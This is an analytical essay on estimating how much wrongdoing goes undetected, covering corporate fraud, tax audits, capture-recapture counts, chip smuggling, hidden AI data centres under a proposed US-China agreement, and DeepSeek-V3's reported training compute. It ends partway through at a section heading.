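In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of the large companies on American stock exchanges. Late that year an accounting scandal brought down one of its clients, the energy company Enron, and Andersen collapsed soon after. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the books closely. Journalists and investors were also looking for similar frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) treats this as a natural experiment. If the scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's former clients, the rate found there shows how common fraud is, and comparing it with the lower rate found at other companies shows what share of fraud is normally detected.

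In any group of companies, the share caught is the share committing fraud multiplied by the detection rate. Dividing the result for other companies by the result for Andersen's clients gives:

caught (others) ÷ caught (Andersen) = [fraud (others) × detection (others)] ÷ [fraud (Andersen) × detection (Andersen)]

Dyck and colleagues assume that fraud was equally common in both groups, so the two fraud terms cancel. They also assume that the scrutiny of Andersen's clients found all the fraud, which makes the last term 1. That leaves only the normal detection rate on the right, and both numbers on the left are observable.

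They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They used four measures to count misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The numbers of cases in each group below are calculated from their published totals and ratios.

| Measure | Andersen's clients | Other companies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
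| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Restated accounts, without clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Shareholder class actions for fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| Enforcement releases by the US securities regulator | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

The best-known figure, 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%), combines the first two rows. Dyck and colleagues prefer these rows because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but not other misconduct, such as the price-fixing at the auction house Sotheby's that led to a class action.

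The first row contains so few cases that its detection rate would be 51% if there had been four frauds at Andersen's clients instead of seven. The combined figure therefore depends mostly on the restatements, which Dyck and colleagues do not regard as a measure of fraud. The "33% for corporate fraud" is largely a detection rate for misstated accounts, whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

Andersen's clients included twice the share of utilities and a much smaller share of banks and insurers than other auditors' clients. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups in 1998–2000 on eight measures and found no statistically significant sign that Andersen's clients were more fraudulent. Four of the measures count only misconduct that was caught, so they could miss a higher rate of fraud if Andersen's clients also hid it better. The other four use scores that predict manipulation from a company's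 published accounts, and on these Andersen's clients looked slightly cleaner, if anything. Restatements were more common among Andersen's clients (16.4% against 13.7%). That difference could be chance, but if it was real, the estimated detection rate for restatements rises from 34% to about 40%.

The restatement result is also fairly stable when Dyck and colleagues remove one industry at a time, staying between 31% and 37%. But the rate for fraud exposed by auditors rises from 29% to 59% without communications and transport companies.

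The scrutiny may also have merely brought forward discoveries that would have come anyway. If so, Andersen's former clients should have had unusually few cases in later years. Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004–2006 and found ratios of 0.98 for enforcement releases and 1.12 for restatements, close to the 1 expected if the two groups no longer differed. The ratio for class actions was 0.63, so the former clients still had more of them. With only 53 cases this may be chance, but it is a reason to be cautious about the 47% in the table.

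The scrutiny almost certainly missed some misconduct. About a quarter of the clients who changed firms kept the same audit partner, who moved with them. If the scrutiny found only 80% of the misconduct, the normal detection rate is 33% × 0.8, or about 26%. Auditors and regulators also became more alert at other companies after Enron, so the measured rate is higher than it would be in normal times. For these reasons, Dyck and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound on the detection rate.

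The 33% detection rate is an upper bound only if the findings were equally reliable for Andersen's former clients and for other companies. An auditor who takes over from a disgraced predecessor risks little by restating a borderline figure, and lawyers may have seen Andersen's former clients as easy targets. The fraud cases in the study are allegations that companies settled out of court, so no judge decided whether anyone had meant to deceive. If the scandal led to weaker accusations as well as more discoveries, the true rate could be higher.

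The estimate has also changed over time. A 2014 draft of the same study, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, put the detection rate at one quarter and concluded that one in seven large companies was committing fraud. The published version changed these figures to one third and one in ten. Another researcher cited in the study used a statistical model of how executives manipulate earnings and estimated a detection rate of only 6%. Respectable estimates of the detection rate for corporate misconduct therefore range from 6% to about 50%.

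### Random tax audits

Tax authorities usually audit returns that look suspicious, so the results are a poor guide to other returns. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) therefore also audits a random sample. According to the IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016*, the sample contained about 45,000 returns for 2001 and about 14,000 a year from 2006. Because the sample is random, analysts can scale up its results to the whole country without guessing how suspicious returns differ from ordinary ones.

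But auditors also miss unreported income in the returns they examine. In a study of 1976 returns, auditors worked without the forms on which employers, banks and others report what they have paid to a taxpayer. The IRS then compared the forms with the auditors' findings. Of the income that was on the forms but that taxpayers had not reported, auditors had missed $2.28 for every dollar they found. The IRS began multiplying the amounts auditors found by 3.28, which implies a detection rate of 1 ÷ 3.28, or 30%. The IRS could not use the comparison to measure how much cash income the auditors had missed, because no form existed for it.

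The IRS now estimates the income that audits miss by comparing auditors instead, a method called detection controlled estimation. Suppose one auditor finds an average of $1,000 in unreported income per return and a colleague finds $400 on very similar returns. The colleague has probably missed about $600 per return. The IRS model adjusts for the auditors' experience and the kinds of return they handle, and scales everyone's findings up to what a hypothetical best auditor would have found.

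For 2001, this method produced multipliers from 2.0 to 4.2, which correspond to detection rates from 50% to 24%. The lowest rate applies to income that is hard to check, such as rents, on the returns of people with moderate incomes and no business. It is close to the 25% that Epoch AI uses for tax evasion, but it covers only one kind of income on one kind of return. For 2014–2016, the correction raised the estimate of tax lost to individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, which implies an overall detection rate of about 52%. The rate was 43% for sole proprietors' income and 24% for income from partnerships and similar businesses.

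GAO's *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the audit agency of the US Congress, points out that the correction can be too small or too large. The model leaves out any kind of evasion that even the best auditor cannot find. If the auditor who finds the most is wrongly counting income as unreported, the model scales up everyone else's results to match those mistakes. The IRS cannot easily check which error is happening, because it cannot audit the same taxpayer twice.

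There is good evidence that random audits missed some kinds of evasion almost completely. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) examined taxpayers who had admitted to hidden foreign accounts during a crackdown between 2009 and 2012. Random audits had rarely found such accounts, even where they existed. They also missed most underreporting by private businesses whose profits count as their owners' income. When a small programme audited such businesses directly, it found that they failed to report about 20% of their net income, five times as much as audits of the owners had detected.

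In the random audits of 2006–2013, the richest 0.01% of Americans appeared to hide less than 1% of their income, compared with 4% to 5% for most people. Guyton and colleagues argue that this gap reflects better concealment by the rich rather than greater honesty. Concealment has a fixed cost, such as the fee for setting up a shell company, so it is worthwhile only for people with a lot to hide. The researchers' corrections add 11% to 29% to total unreported income. A detection rate that is roughly right overall can therefore be badly wrong for the most sophisticated offenders.

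All these rates describe what auditors find in the returns they examine, but most returns are never audited. GAO reports that Americans fail to pay $496 billion of tax on time each year, and that late payments and enforcement eventually recover $68 billion, or 14%, of it. That 14% measures collection rather than detection, but it is closer to what ordinary enforcement achieves. Chip smuggling has so far faced only ordinary enforcement. The random chip inspections that Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023 would be the equivalent of the IRS sample.

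### Two overlapping lists

The overlap between two incomplete lists of the same hidden population shows roughly how many people or cases are missing from both. The method is called capture–recapture, and Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, explains it with a fish pond. Somebody catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of 100 fish contains 20 marked ones. Marked fish are therefore probably about 20% of the fish in the pond, and since there are 100 of them, the pond holds about 500.

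The same reasoning works for any two lists. The share of list A that also appears on list B is an estimate of the chance that any case is on list B:

overlap ÷ A = B ÷ total

Rearranging this gives:

total = A × B ÷ overlap

The formula requires independence, which means that being on list A does not change a case's chance of being on list B. If cases on one list are more likely than other cases to be on the second, the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too low. If they are less likely, the estimate is too high. The population must also stay the same while both lists are compiled, and the analyst must be able to recognise when two entries are the same case.

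This method can fail badly, as a calculation from Epoch AI's tables of smuggling cases shows. Epoch AI did not make this calculation itself. The tables list twelve cases of diversion and about six of resale with a stated quantity, and five cases appear on both lists. The formula gives 12 × 6 ÷ 5, or about 14 smuggling operations. Since the two lists already contain 13 different cases, only one or so would remain undiscovered. This is hard to believe, because one newspaper alone counted about 70 vendors of smuggled chips.

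The total is too low because both lists drew on the same news stories. A reporter who interviews a broker learns where the chips came from and who bought them, so the case enters both lists. If 100 operations existed and the lists were independent, the expected overlap would be 12 × 6 ÷ 100, or less than one case, rather than the five observed.

Deciding which cases match is also a problem. The sixth resale case is the Financial Times's $1 billion estimate, which may include servers from the Supermicro case. Counting it as a match with that case would give an overlap of six and an estimated total of exactly 12, implying that no cases remain undiscovered.

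### The dispute over counts of modern slavery

Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to Britain's interior ministry, used a more elaborate version of the method to estimate the number of trafficking victims in the country. The authorities knew of 2,744 potential victims in 2013 from five lists, one each for cases identified through local councils, charities, the police, other government bodies and the public. Only 221 people were on more than one list.

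With more than two lists, an analyst can estimate some of the dependence between them instead of assuming there is none. Silverman found, for example, that victims on a local council's list were more likely to be on the police list too, perhaps because councils and police refer cases to each other. Victims reported by the public were less likely to be on the police list. After adjusting for such links, he estimated that there were 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims, so the authorities knew of 20% to 30% of them.

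Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) concluded in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that the method is unsuitable for this purpose. One of their objections is that the published interval is too narrow. The five lists form ten pairs, but the published model adjusts for dependence in only six, chosen by statistical tests on the same data. Adjusting for all ten barely changed the central estimate but widened the interval from 9,889–13,063 to 6,155–20,761.

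Whitehead and colleagues' other objection, that the model may miss some links between lists, is harder to answer. Several agencies may notice careless traffickers, while none notices the competent ones. The model can adjust for links between pairs of lists, but it assumes that no further links exist among three or more. Researchers cannot properly test this assumption with the data, and Whitehead and colleagues found that the estimate is unsound if the assumption is false. They also point to two published estimates of the number of victims in the Netherlands in 2014, 17,812 and 7,840. Both come from this family of methods, yet their 95% intervals do not overlap.

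Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020), some of whom had worked on the British and Dutch estimates, responded to the criticism in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. However, Silverman, the original analyst, gives some support to the point about the interval. His later paper, *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery*, reports that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers, and that other ways of choosing a model may pick one of these. He developed a new approach that gave stable results for the data he tried. Stable results give some reassurance about the choice of model, but they do not reveal victims whom no agency could have found.

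Statisticians are also trying capture–recapture on online crime. Silverman, in *Modern Slavery Research*, describes ongoing work with Rowland Seymour on reports of online child sexual abuse, which typically include the internet addresses of the computers involved. The set of addresses in use changes as people block some and owners abandon others, so the researchers are combining capture–recapture with a model of how addresses come and go. Abusers of an AI service who open new accounts after a ban would create the same difficulty. Databases of AI incidents would have the same problem as Epoch AI's two tables if they took their cases from the same news reports.

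### Borrowing a rate from another field

In 2005 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), adopted the old American multipliers, which came from comparing audits with payment forms, and it used them for years. According to HMRC's *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020), the American categories of error did not fully match the British ones, so analysts used whichever seemed closest. British auditors could also see most of the information that the American auditors had lacked. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund recommended that Britain produce its own multipliers.

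HMRC tried to copy the newer American method but had too few audits per auditor. For some of its 2020 estimates, it instead asked groups of experienced auditors how much they thought audits missed, showed them the average answer and let them revise their own over three rounds. It still used the American multipliers for other estimates. The multiplier for business income was 1.9, with a range of 1.0 to 3.1, which implies a detection rate between about a third and 100%. The range was this wide even though the multiplier came from the same kind of offence.

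Extrapolating from fraud and tax evasion to chip smuggling is a much larger step. Defrauded shareholders have a reason to sue, and tax inspectors can compare a return with what banks and employers report. The buyer and seller of a smuggled chip are both satisfied, so neither has much reason to complain to the American authorities, which suggests a lower detection rate. But smugglers need large numbers of chips that very few manufacturers make, so investigators have an obvious place to start. It is unclear which difference matters more, so the fraud and tax rates make 25% plausible but are not a reason to prefer it strongly to 15% or 50%.

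The rates also measure different things. The Andersen rate is a share of cases and the tax rates are shares of money, while estimating smuggled computing power requires a share of volume. If the twelve cases in Epoch AI's list, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, are a third of all cases, then 24 remain hidden. If the hidden cases are as large as the average known one, they would add 564,000 H100-equivalents, and the list would contain a third of the volume. If they resemble the ten smaller cases, which average about 3,000 each, they would add only 72,000, and the list would contain about 80% of the volume.

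## Hidden data centres under an international AI agreement

Export controls try to keep chips out of one country, but an international agreement to limit AI development would need to account for the chips in every country, including its signatories. Inspectors could monitor declared data centres, but a government that meant to cheat would declare most of its chips and hide the rest. The agreement's effectiveness would therefore depend on how large a secret data centre could grow before anyone noticed.

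The size that matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, four of which set a maximum size for a training run. The strictest limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, another is 10²⁵, and two are 10²⁷. If a hidden cluster ran at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, it would reach these limits after roughly the following times:

| Hidden capacity (H100-equivalents) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
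|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 months | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 2 weeks | 5 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 1.5 days | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 3.5 hours | 1.5 days | 5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 20 minutes | 3.5 hours | 2 weeks |

Inspectors could probably ignore anything below 10,000 H100-equivalents under the loosest limit, but they could not ignore even 100 chips in a shipping container under the strictest. The proposal with the strictest limit would require monitoring of clusters of about 16 H100s or more.

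### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the largest possible hidden cluster by subtraction. They start from Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million AI chips in the world, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million too, which would leave "on the order of a million" chips. (They write of chips, but the amounts match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents.)

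The subtraction itself gives 4.5 million. Reducing that to one million relies on a judgement about what further research would find, and nobody has done that research yet. Even one million is a generous limit for a single facility, though, because the untraced chips probably belong to many owners in many countries, and no government could gather all of them in one place.

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats a chip with a known owner as accounted for. That makes sense if the suspected cheat is an obscure company. Under a treaty, the suspect is a government, which could order a well-known company to move 50,000 of its chips to a secret site. The company would still appear in Epoch AI's figures as their owner. To rule this out, inspectors need to know where the chips are, and outsiders know much less about chips' locations than about their owners. When Koopmanschap and Barten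 wrote, Epoch AI had identified the data centres housing 15% of the world's AI chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so most of the rest is surely in ordinary data centres it has not catalogued, but outsiders cannot yet tell these from hidden ones.

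### Bookkeeping errors and missing plutonium

In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake in its chip ownership figures. It had not properly subtracted the Nvidia chips held by the cloud company Oracle from "Other", the category for owners it does not list separately, which inflated both "Other" and the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5%. *How to Catch a GPU* appeared three months later, so the error probably does not affect its figures. But the error was as large as the amount that Koopmanschap and Barten think may be truly missing, so anyone looking for hidden chips in the uncorrected data could have mistaken it for concealment.

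Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty for decades. Some plants handle plutonium as a powder or in solution, where nobody can count it piece by piece. The operator instead measures what enters, what leaves and what is in stock, and calculates:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, even at a plant where nothing has been stolen, because weighing and chemical sampling are slightly inaccurate and some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes. A positive result therefore doesn't prove theft, and measurement error can also hide a real loss by bringing the result to zero. Inspectors compare the result with the error they expect from the instruments.

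Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the standard error of its annual balance is 1% of that, or 80 kilograms. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency want a 95% chance of noticing a theft, and they are willing to raise a false alarm in 5% of years without one. The theft then has to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or 264 kilograms. The agency considers 8 kilograms roughly enough for one bomb. At a plant a tenth of the size with the same percentage error, the detectable amount would be about 26 kilograms. The amount that someone could steal unnoticed therefore grows with the amount the plant processes, so inspectors also rely on seals, cameras and more frequent stocktaking.

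By the same arithmetic, a large number of chips could go undetected. If the estimate of world production had a standard error of 5%, that alone would be about 1 million H100-equivalents, and a shortfall would have to exceed 3 million to be detectable. With an error of 1%, the threshold would still be almost 700,000. The world's stock is also growing quickly, so the same percentage error will allow a larger hidden stock to go undetected each year.

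Chips are easier to account for than dissolved plutonium because they are separate objects. Nuclear inspectors count sealed fuel assemblies at a power station instead of weighing them, and a count can in principle be exact. Epoch AI's totals have percentage errors because outsiders have to infer the number of chips, but manufacturers know how many they made. If an agreement gave inspectors access to factory records and serial numbers, they could turn the residual into a list of particular missing chips and try to find them.

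### What a data centre looks like from outside

Without such a list, inspectors would have to look for buildings. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outside. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what an observer might see at three sizes:

| Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | Likely cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
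|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few small outdoor units next to a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

The largest of these facilities needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres, which makes its cooling conspicuous. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. But the United States has nearly 6 million commercial buildings, most of them small, so 3% of the smaller ones is still more than 100,000 buildings. To identify a data centre, an analyst would have to notice not just a cooling tower but a cooling array far too big for the building beneath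 it.

Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller data centres. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, while demand from most commercial buildings falls in the evening. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. Aluminium smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run day and night, as do 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A list of steady 10 MW users might contain a few thousand sites, which a determined government could check one by one. A 0.1 MW data centre would be hidden among millions of ordinary customers.

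These sizes assume H100s, and newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for an H100, but does the work of 2.5 H100s. With the same overheads, 10 MW would power enough B200s to match about 17,500 H100s. If satellites can reliably find only sites above 10 MW, the computing power that fits below that limit increases with each generation of chips, even if nobody gets better at hiding it.

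### A satellite classifier with four misses

The 10 MW limit is based mainly on one test of a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to identify data centres from satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

Four misses are weak evidence that small data centres cannot be detected. A classifier with a 50% chance of finding each one would miss all four about 6% of the time. The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large data centres were in the sample. If there were ten, a classifier that finds only 75% of large data centres would still find all ten about 6% of the time. If there were 100, its true detection rate is probably above 97%. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit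 comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

They also give no false positive rate, which matters a lot when searching a whole country. If a classifier examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to rule out 10,000 buildings to find perhaps one or two data centres. Any test of this kind also has to use known data centres, and few of their owners were trying to hide them.

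Epoch AI searches satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, but its analysts usually learn roughly where to look from news reports, company announcements or building permits. In one case, they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. The builders of a secret data centre would publish no announcement, so analysts might have to search a whole country instead of a county. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as one of several verification methods.

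Once analysts have found a site, they can learn a fair amount about its size from images. Epoch AI estimated the cooling capacity of a Google data centre in Omaha from its seven cooling towers, each with two fans, and the result almost exactly matched a permit document. The method fails if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first estimated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings are a more worrying case for treaty inspectors because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter. But Amazon was not trying to hide anything when it built them this way, which suggests that a lack of visible cooling is poor evidence that a large building contains no chips.

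### Deliberate concealment and combined searches

Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. They think that deliberate hiding would be difficult for a facility of 100,000 but could not be ruled out. A builder could put the chips underground or inside an existing factory and generate electricity on the site, so that no utility had a record of it. Inspectors would learn little from network traffic, because the heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building. Seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of pumps and fans, even underground, but only from nearby, so inspectors could use them to confirm a suspicion about one site but not to search a country.

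Combining several methods should raise the chance of finding a hidden data centre. Suppose satellites have a 50% chance of finding one, electricity records 40% and informants 30%. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 79%.

That calculation is too optimistic if the same precautions defeat several methods at once. Imagine that half of all builders are careless and half are skilled, with these chances of detection:

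| Method | Careless builder | Skilled builder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Electricity records | 75% | 5% | 40% |
| Informants | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| At least one method | 99% | 23% | 61% |

Each method has the same average success rate as before, but the combined rate falls from 79% to 61%. If all three methods find nothing and a hidden data centre exists, its builder is almost certainly skilled. The middle column also describes a government that has prepared for years better than the average does. Against such a builder, the three methods combined succeed less than a quarter of the time.

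Koopmanschap and Barten regard visual detection and power monitoring as independent, because a site that looks like an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of electricity. This is reasonable for a warehouse on the public grid, but less so for the covert Chinese programme in the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is built under a hydroelectric dam. The dam could supply the chips directly, river water could carry away their heat, and the rock would hide the building, so one choice of location would weaken all the physical detection methods. Informants are more nearly independent of the other methods, because building deeper underground does not make workers more loyal and may require more of them.

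### How much China could hide under Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a scenario recommending what governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and audit each other's data centres. The group estimates that by the start of the deal, China could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year in advance, and that both China's diversion and the United States' part of the plan are carried out competently.

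Hidden chips could come from the existing stock, new production or a secret factory. Plan A would trace the existing stock. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. The AI Futures Project expects them to find 98.5% of existing chips this way. Auditors in the factories would check that every new chip went to a licensed data centre. A secret factory is the least likely source for now. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a plant able to make advanced AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly.

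The scenario's world contains about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval corresponds to between 200,000 and 2.8 million of them. The group's median for a secret project is about 1.5 million before allowing for detection, while China has about 500,000 in the branch of the story where it cheats. These amounts are small by the standard of plutonium accounting. A 1% error in a stock of 200 million is 2 million, which is more than the median secret project, so investigators could not find a project of that size by subtracting one total from another and would have to trace individual chips.

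The AI Futures Project's estimate is far lower than the one from public data, where one million missing chips out of 20.2 million is 5% and the full 4.5 million is 22%. This is partly because the project considers a single country and assumes investigators can see private records. Still, the upper end of its interval seems low. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is 1.4% of 20.2 million. Under a deal, China might declare most of those chips, and the United States would be trying much harder to trace them than it does now. But the comparison suggests that 98.5% is a target for a well-run search rather than a cautious forecast.

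The interval describes how much China could hide before there was "unambiguous evidence" of it. China could presumably hide less without arousing suspicion, because a government usually gets hints, such as an engineer who changes jobs and disappears from view or a shipment that arrives a few servers short, before it gets proof. It could hide even less if the United States were willing to demand an inspection after every hint. But if China expected a deal three years ahead, it could hide more, because it could divert chips for three years instead of one.

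### Would a hidden 1% matter?

The AI Futures Project accepts that Plan A could leave some computing power hidden, but argues that it would be too little to give a secret project a decisive advantage. If the secret project has 500,000 H100-equivalents and half of the declared 200 million are used for AI research, the declared effort has 200 times as much computing power. According to Alexander, the group calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan is meant to have achieved its purpose by then.

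That argument depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress. In the discussion of the plan, one critic objected that researchers might discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to make a dangerous AI on modest hardware. A tenfold gain in efficiency would make 500,000 hidden H100s as useful as 5 million are today. Declared data centres would benefit from the same discovery unless a treaty capped their capabilities. The AI Futures Project replies that Plan A slows research on algorithms and lets progress come mostly from adding monitored chips, because a secret project can copy published algorithms but not chips.

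Another critic would dismantle the factories that make advanced chips and destroy many existing chips. This would be easier to verify than a limit on research, but it would make each hidden chip more important. The AI Futures Project points out that 100,000 secret chips would give little advantage in a world full of monitored data centres, but might give a large one in a world without them.

Plan A could produce such a world if it collapsed. The plan deters cheating partly by having each side threaten to destroy the other's data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this balance is fragile, because presidents change, support for a pause may weaken, and a government that hesitates for a few days could lose. If the two sides carried out the threat and destroyed 95% of the declared 200 million H100-equivalents, a secret stock of 500,000 would rise from 0.25% of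 the world's computing power to about 5%. Both sides therefore have a reason to keep a hidden reserve, even if neither intends to break the agreement first.

A covert project that relies on hoarded chips may become less likely to succeed the longer it takes. The critic who favours dismantling the factories believes that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If that is right, a project that needs a decade and cannot replace its chips will run out of them before it finishes. Even if only a tenth failed each year, a million chips would shrink to about 350,000 in ten years. The same critic puts the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70%. Spread evenly over a decade, that would be about 11% a year. This is one person's guess, but it shows that a project could be likely to escape detection in any given year and still probably be discovered before it finishes.

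### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Many verification proposals focus on tracking chips through the supply chain, with searches for secret buildings as a backup. One reason is that a developer may no longer need a single large building. Distributed training lets several data centres work on one model, so a government could replace one conspicuous site of 10,000 chips with ten sites of 1,000. Each would draw about 1 MW and look like a hospital or supermarket from above, but the total number of chips would stay the same.

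Very few companies are also involved in making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips require. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these firms could register every chip at its source. Registration works equally well for 100 chips and 100,000, so unlike a search for buildings, it does not get harder as the permitted amount of computing power falls.

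If registration succeeds, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. After that the hidden stock cannot grow, and it gradually wears out. Chips could also sign messages with a secret key stored inside them, which would help inspectors verify their location without visiting. But anyone who extracted a chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

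None of this helps much with chips that manufacturers have already sold, many of which have since changed owners. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics cards, which exist in enormous numbers and can do some of the same work. A register of where chips are doesn't show what they are calculating, so a government could still do secret work inside declared sites.

### How much uncertainty governments accept

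Negotiators faced similar questions when they tried to ban nuclear tests. In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that about 180 monitoring posts could monitor underground explosions down to roughly five kilotons. Within months, data from an American test suggested that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The physicist Albert Latter then showed that a bomb set off in a large cavity would produce a much weaker signal. The smallest explosion that could be detected therefore depended on how much effort a country was willing to put into hiding it, and the same is true of data centres.

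The remaining argument was about on-site inspections of suspicious tremors. The United States at first wanted 20 a year and by early 1963 had come down to seven, partly because seismology had improved. The Soviet Union offered two or three. Seismology alone could not settle the number, because it also depended on how much harm a few undetected small tests would do and how much each government wanted a treaty. They could not agree, so the 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where cheating was easy to detect, but not underground. A treaty banning all tests followed in 1996, with a far better monitoring network. The US Senate still rejected it three years later, partly because opponents considered the remaining uncertainty too great.

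Detection does not have to be certain to deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* takes this idea from cryptography, where a "covert adversary" is one that cheats only if it expects to remain undiscovered. In a simple version, a government has no reason to cheat if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > chance of success × gain from success

If inspectors had the 23% chance of finding a skilled builder from the example above, the penalty for being caught would have to be at least 3.3 times the gain to deter building. Trade sanctions might be enough to deter a builder seeking a modest commercial advantage. A government that expected its hidden data centre to bring lasting military dominance might think the gain worth almost any penalty, and inspectors would then need a much higher chance of finding it.

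## DeepSeek-V3 and the computing power behind a published training figure

Inspectors who know where every chip is still have to find out how its owner has used it. Outsiders usually start from the developer's own figure when they estimate how much computing power went into a model, but in January 2025 many of them did not believe the figure from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had just released R1, which scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on standard tests. It had built R1 on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, and had put the cost of training V3 at less than $6 million. Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in one day, according to Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again*, and some critics accused DeepSeek of hiding most of the computing power it had used.

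The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains enough detail to check the figure:

| Quantity | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token |
| Training data | 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Pre-training, the long first stage | 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s |
| Later stages | 0.124 million chip-hours |
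| Cost of all stages | $5.576 million, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour |

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with export rules on sales to China. It does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

### Six operations per parameter per token

When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. During training, the computer must also work out how to adjust the parameters to reduce the model's error. It goes back through the model and calculates how the error depends on each layer's parameters and on each layer's inputs. Each of these calculations takes about another 2 FLOP per parameter, so the total is 6:

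training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For DeepSeek-V3, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule leaves out some of the arithmetic a model uses to compare tokens, so the true figure is probably a little higher.

The formula counts only active parameters because DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model with many specialised parts that uses only a few of them for each token. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

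### Testing the claim against the chip's speed

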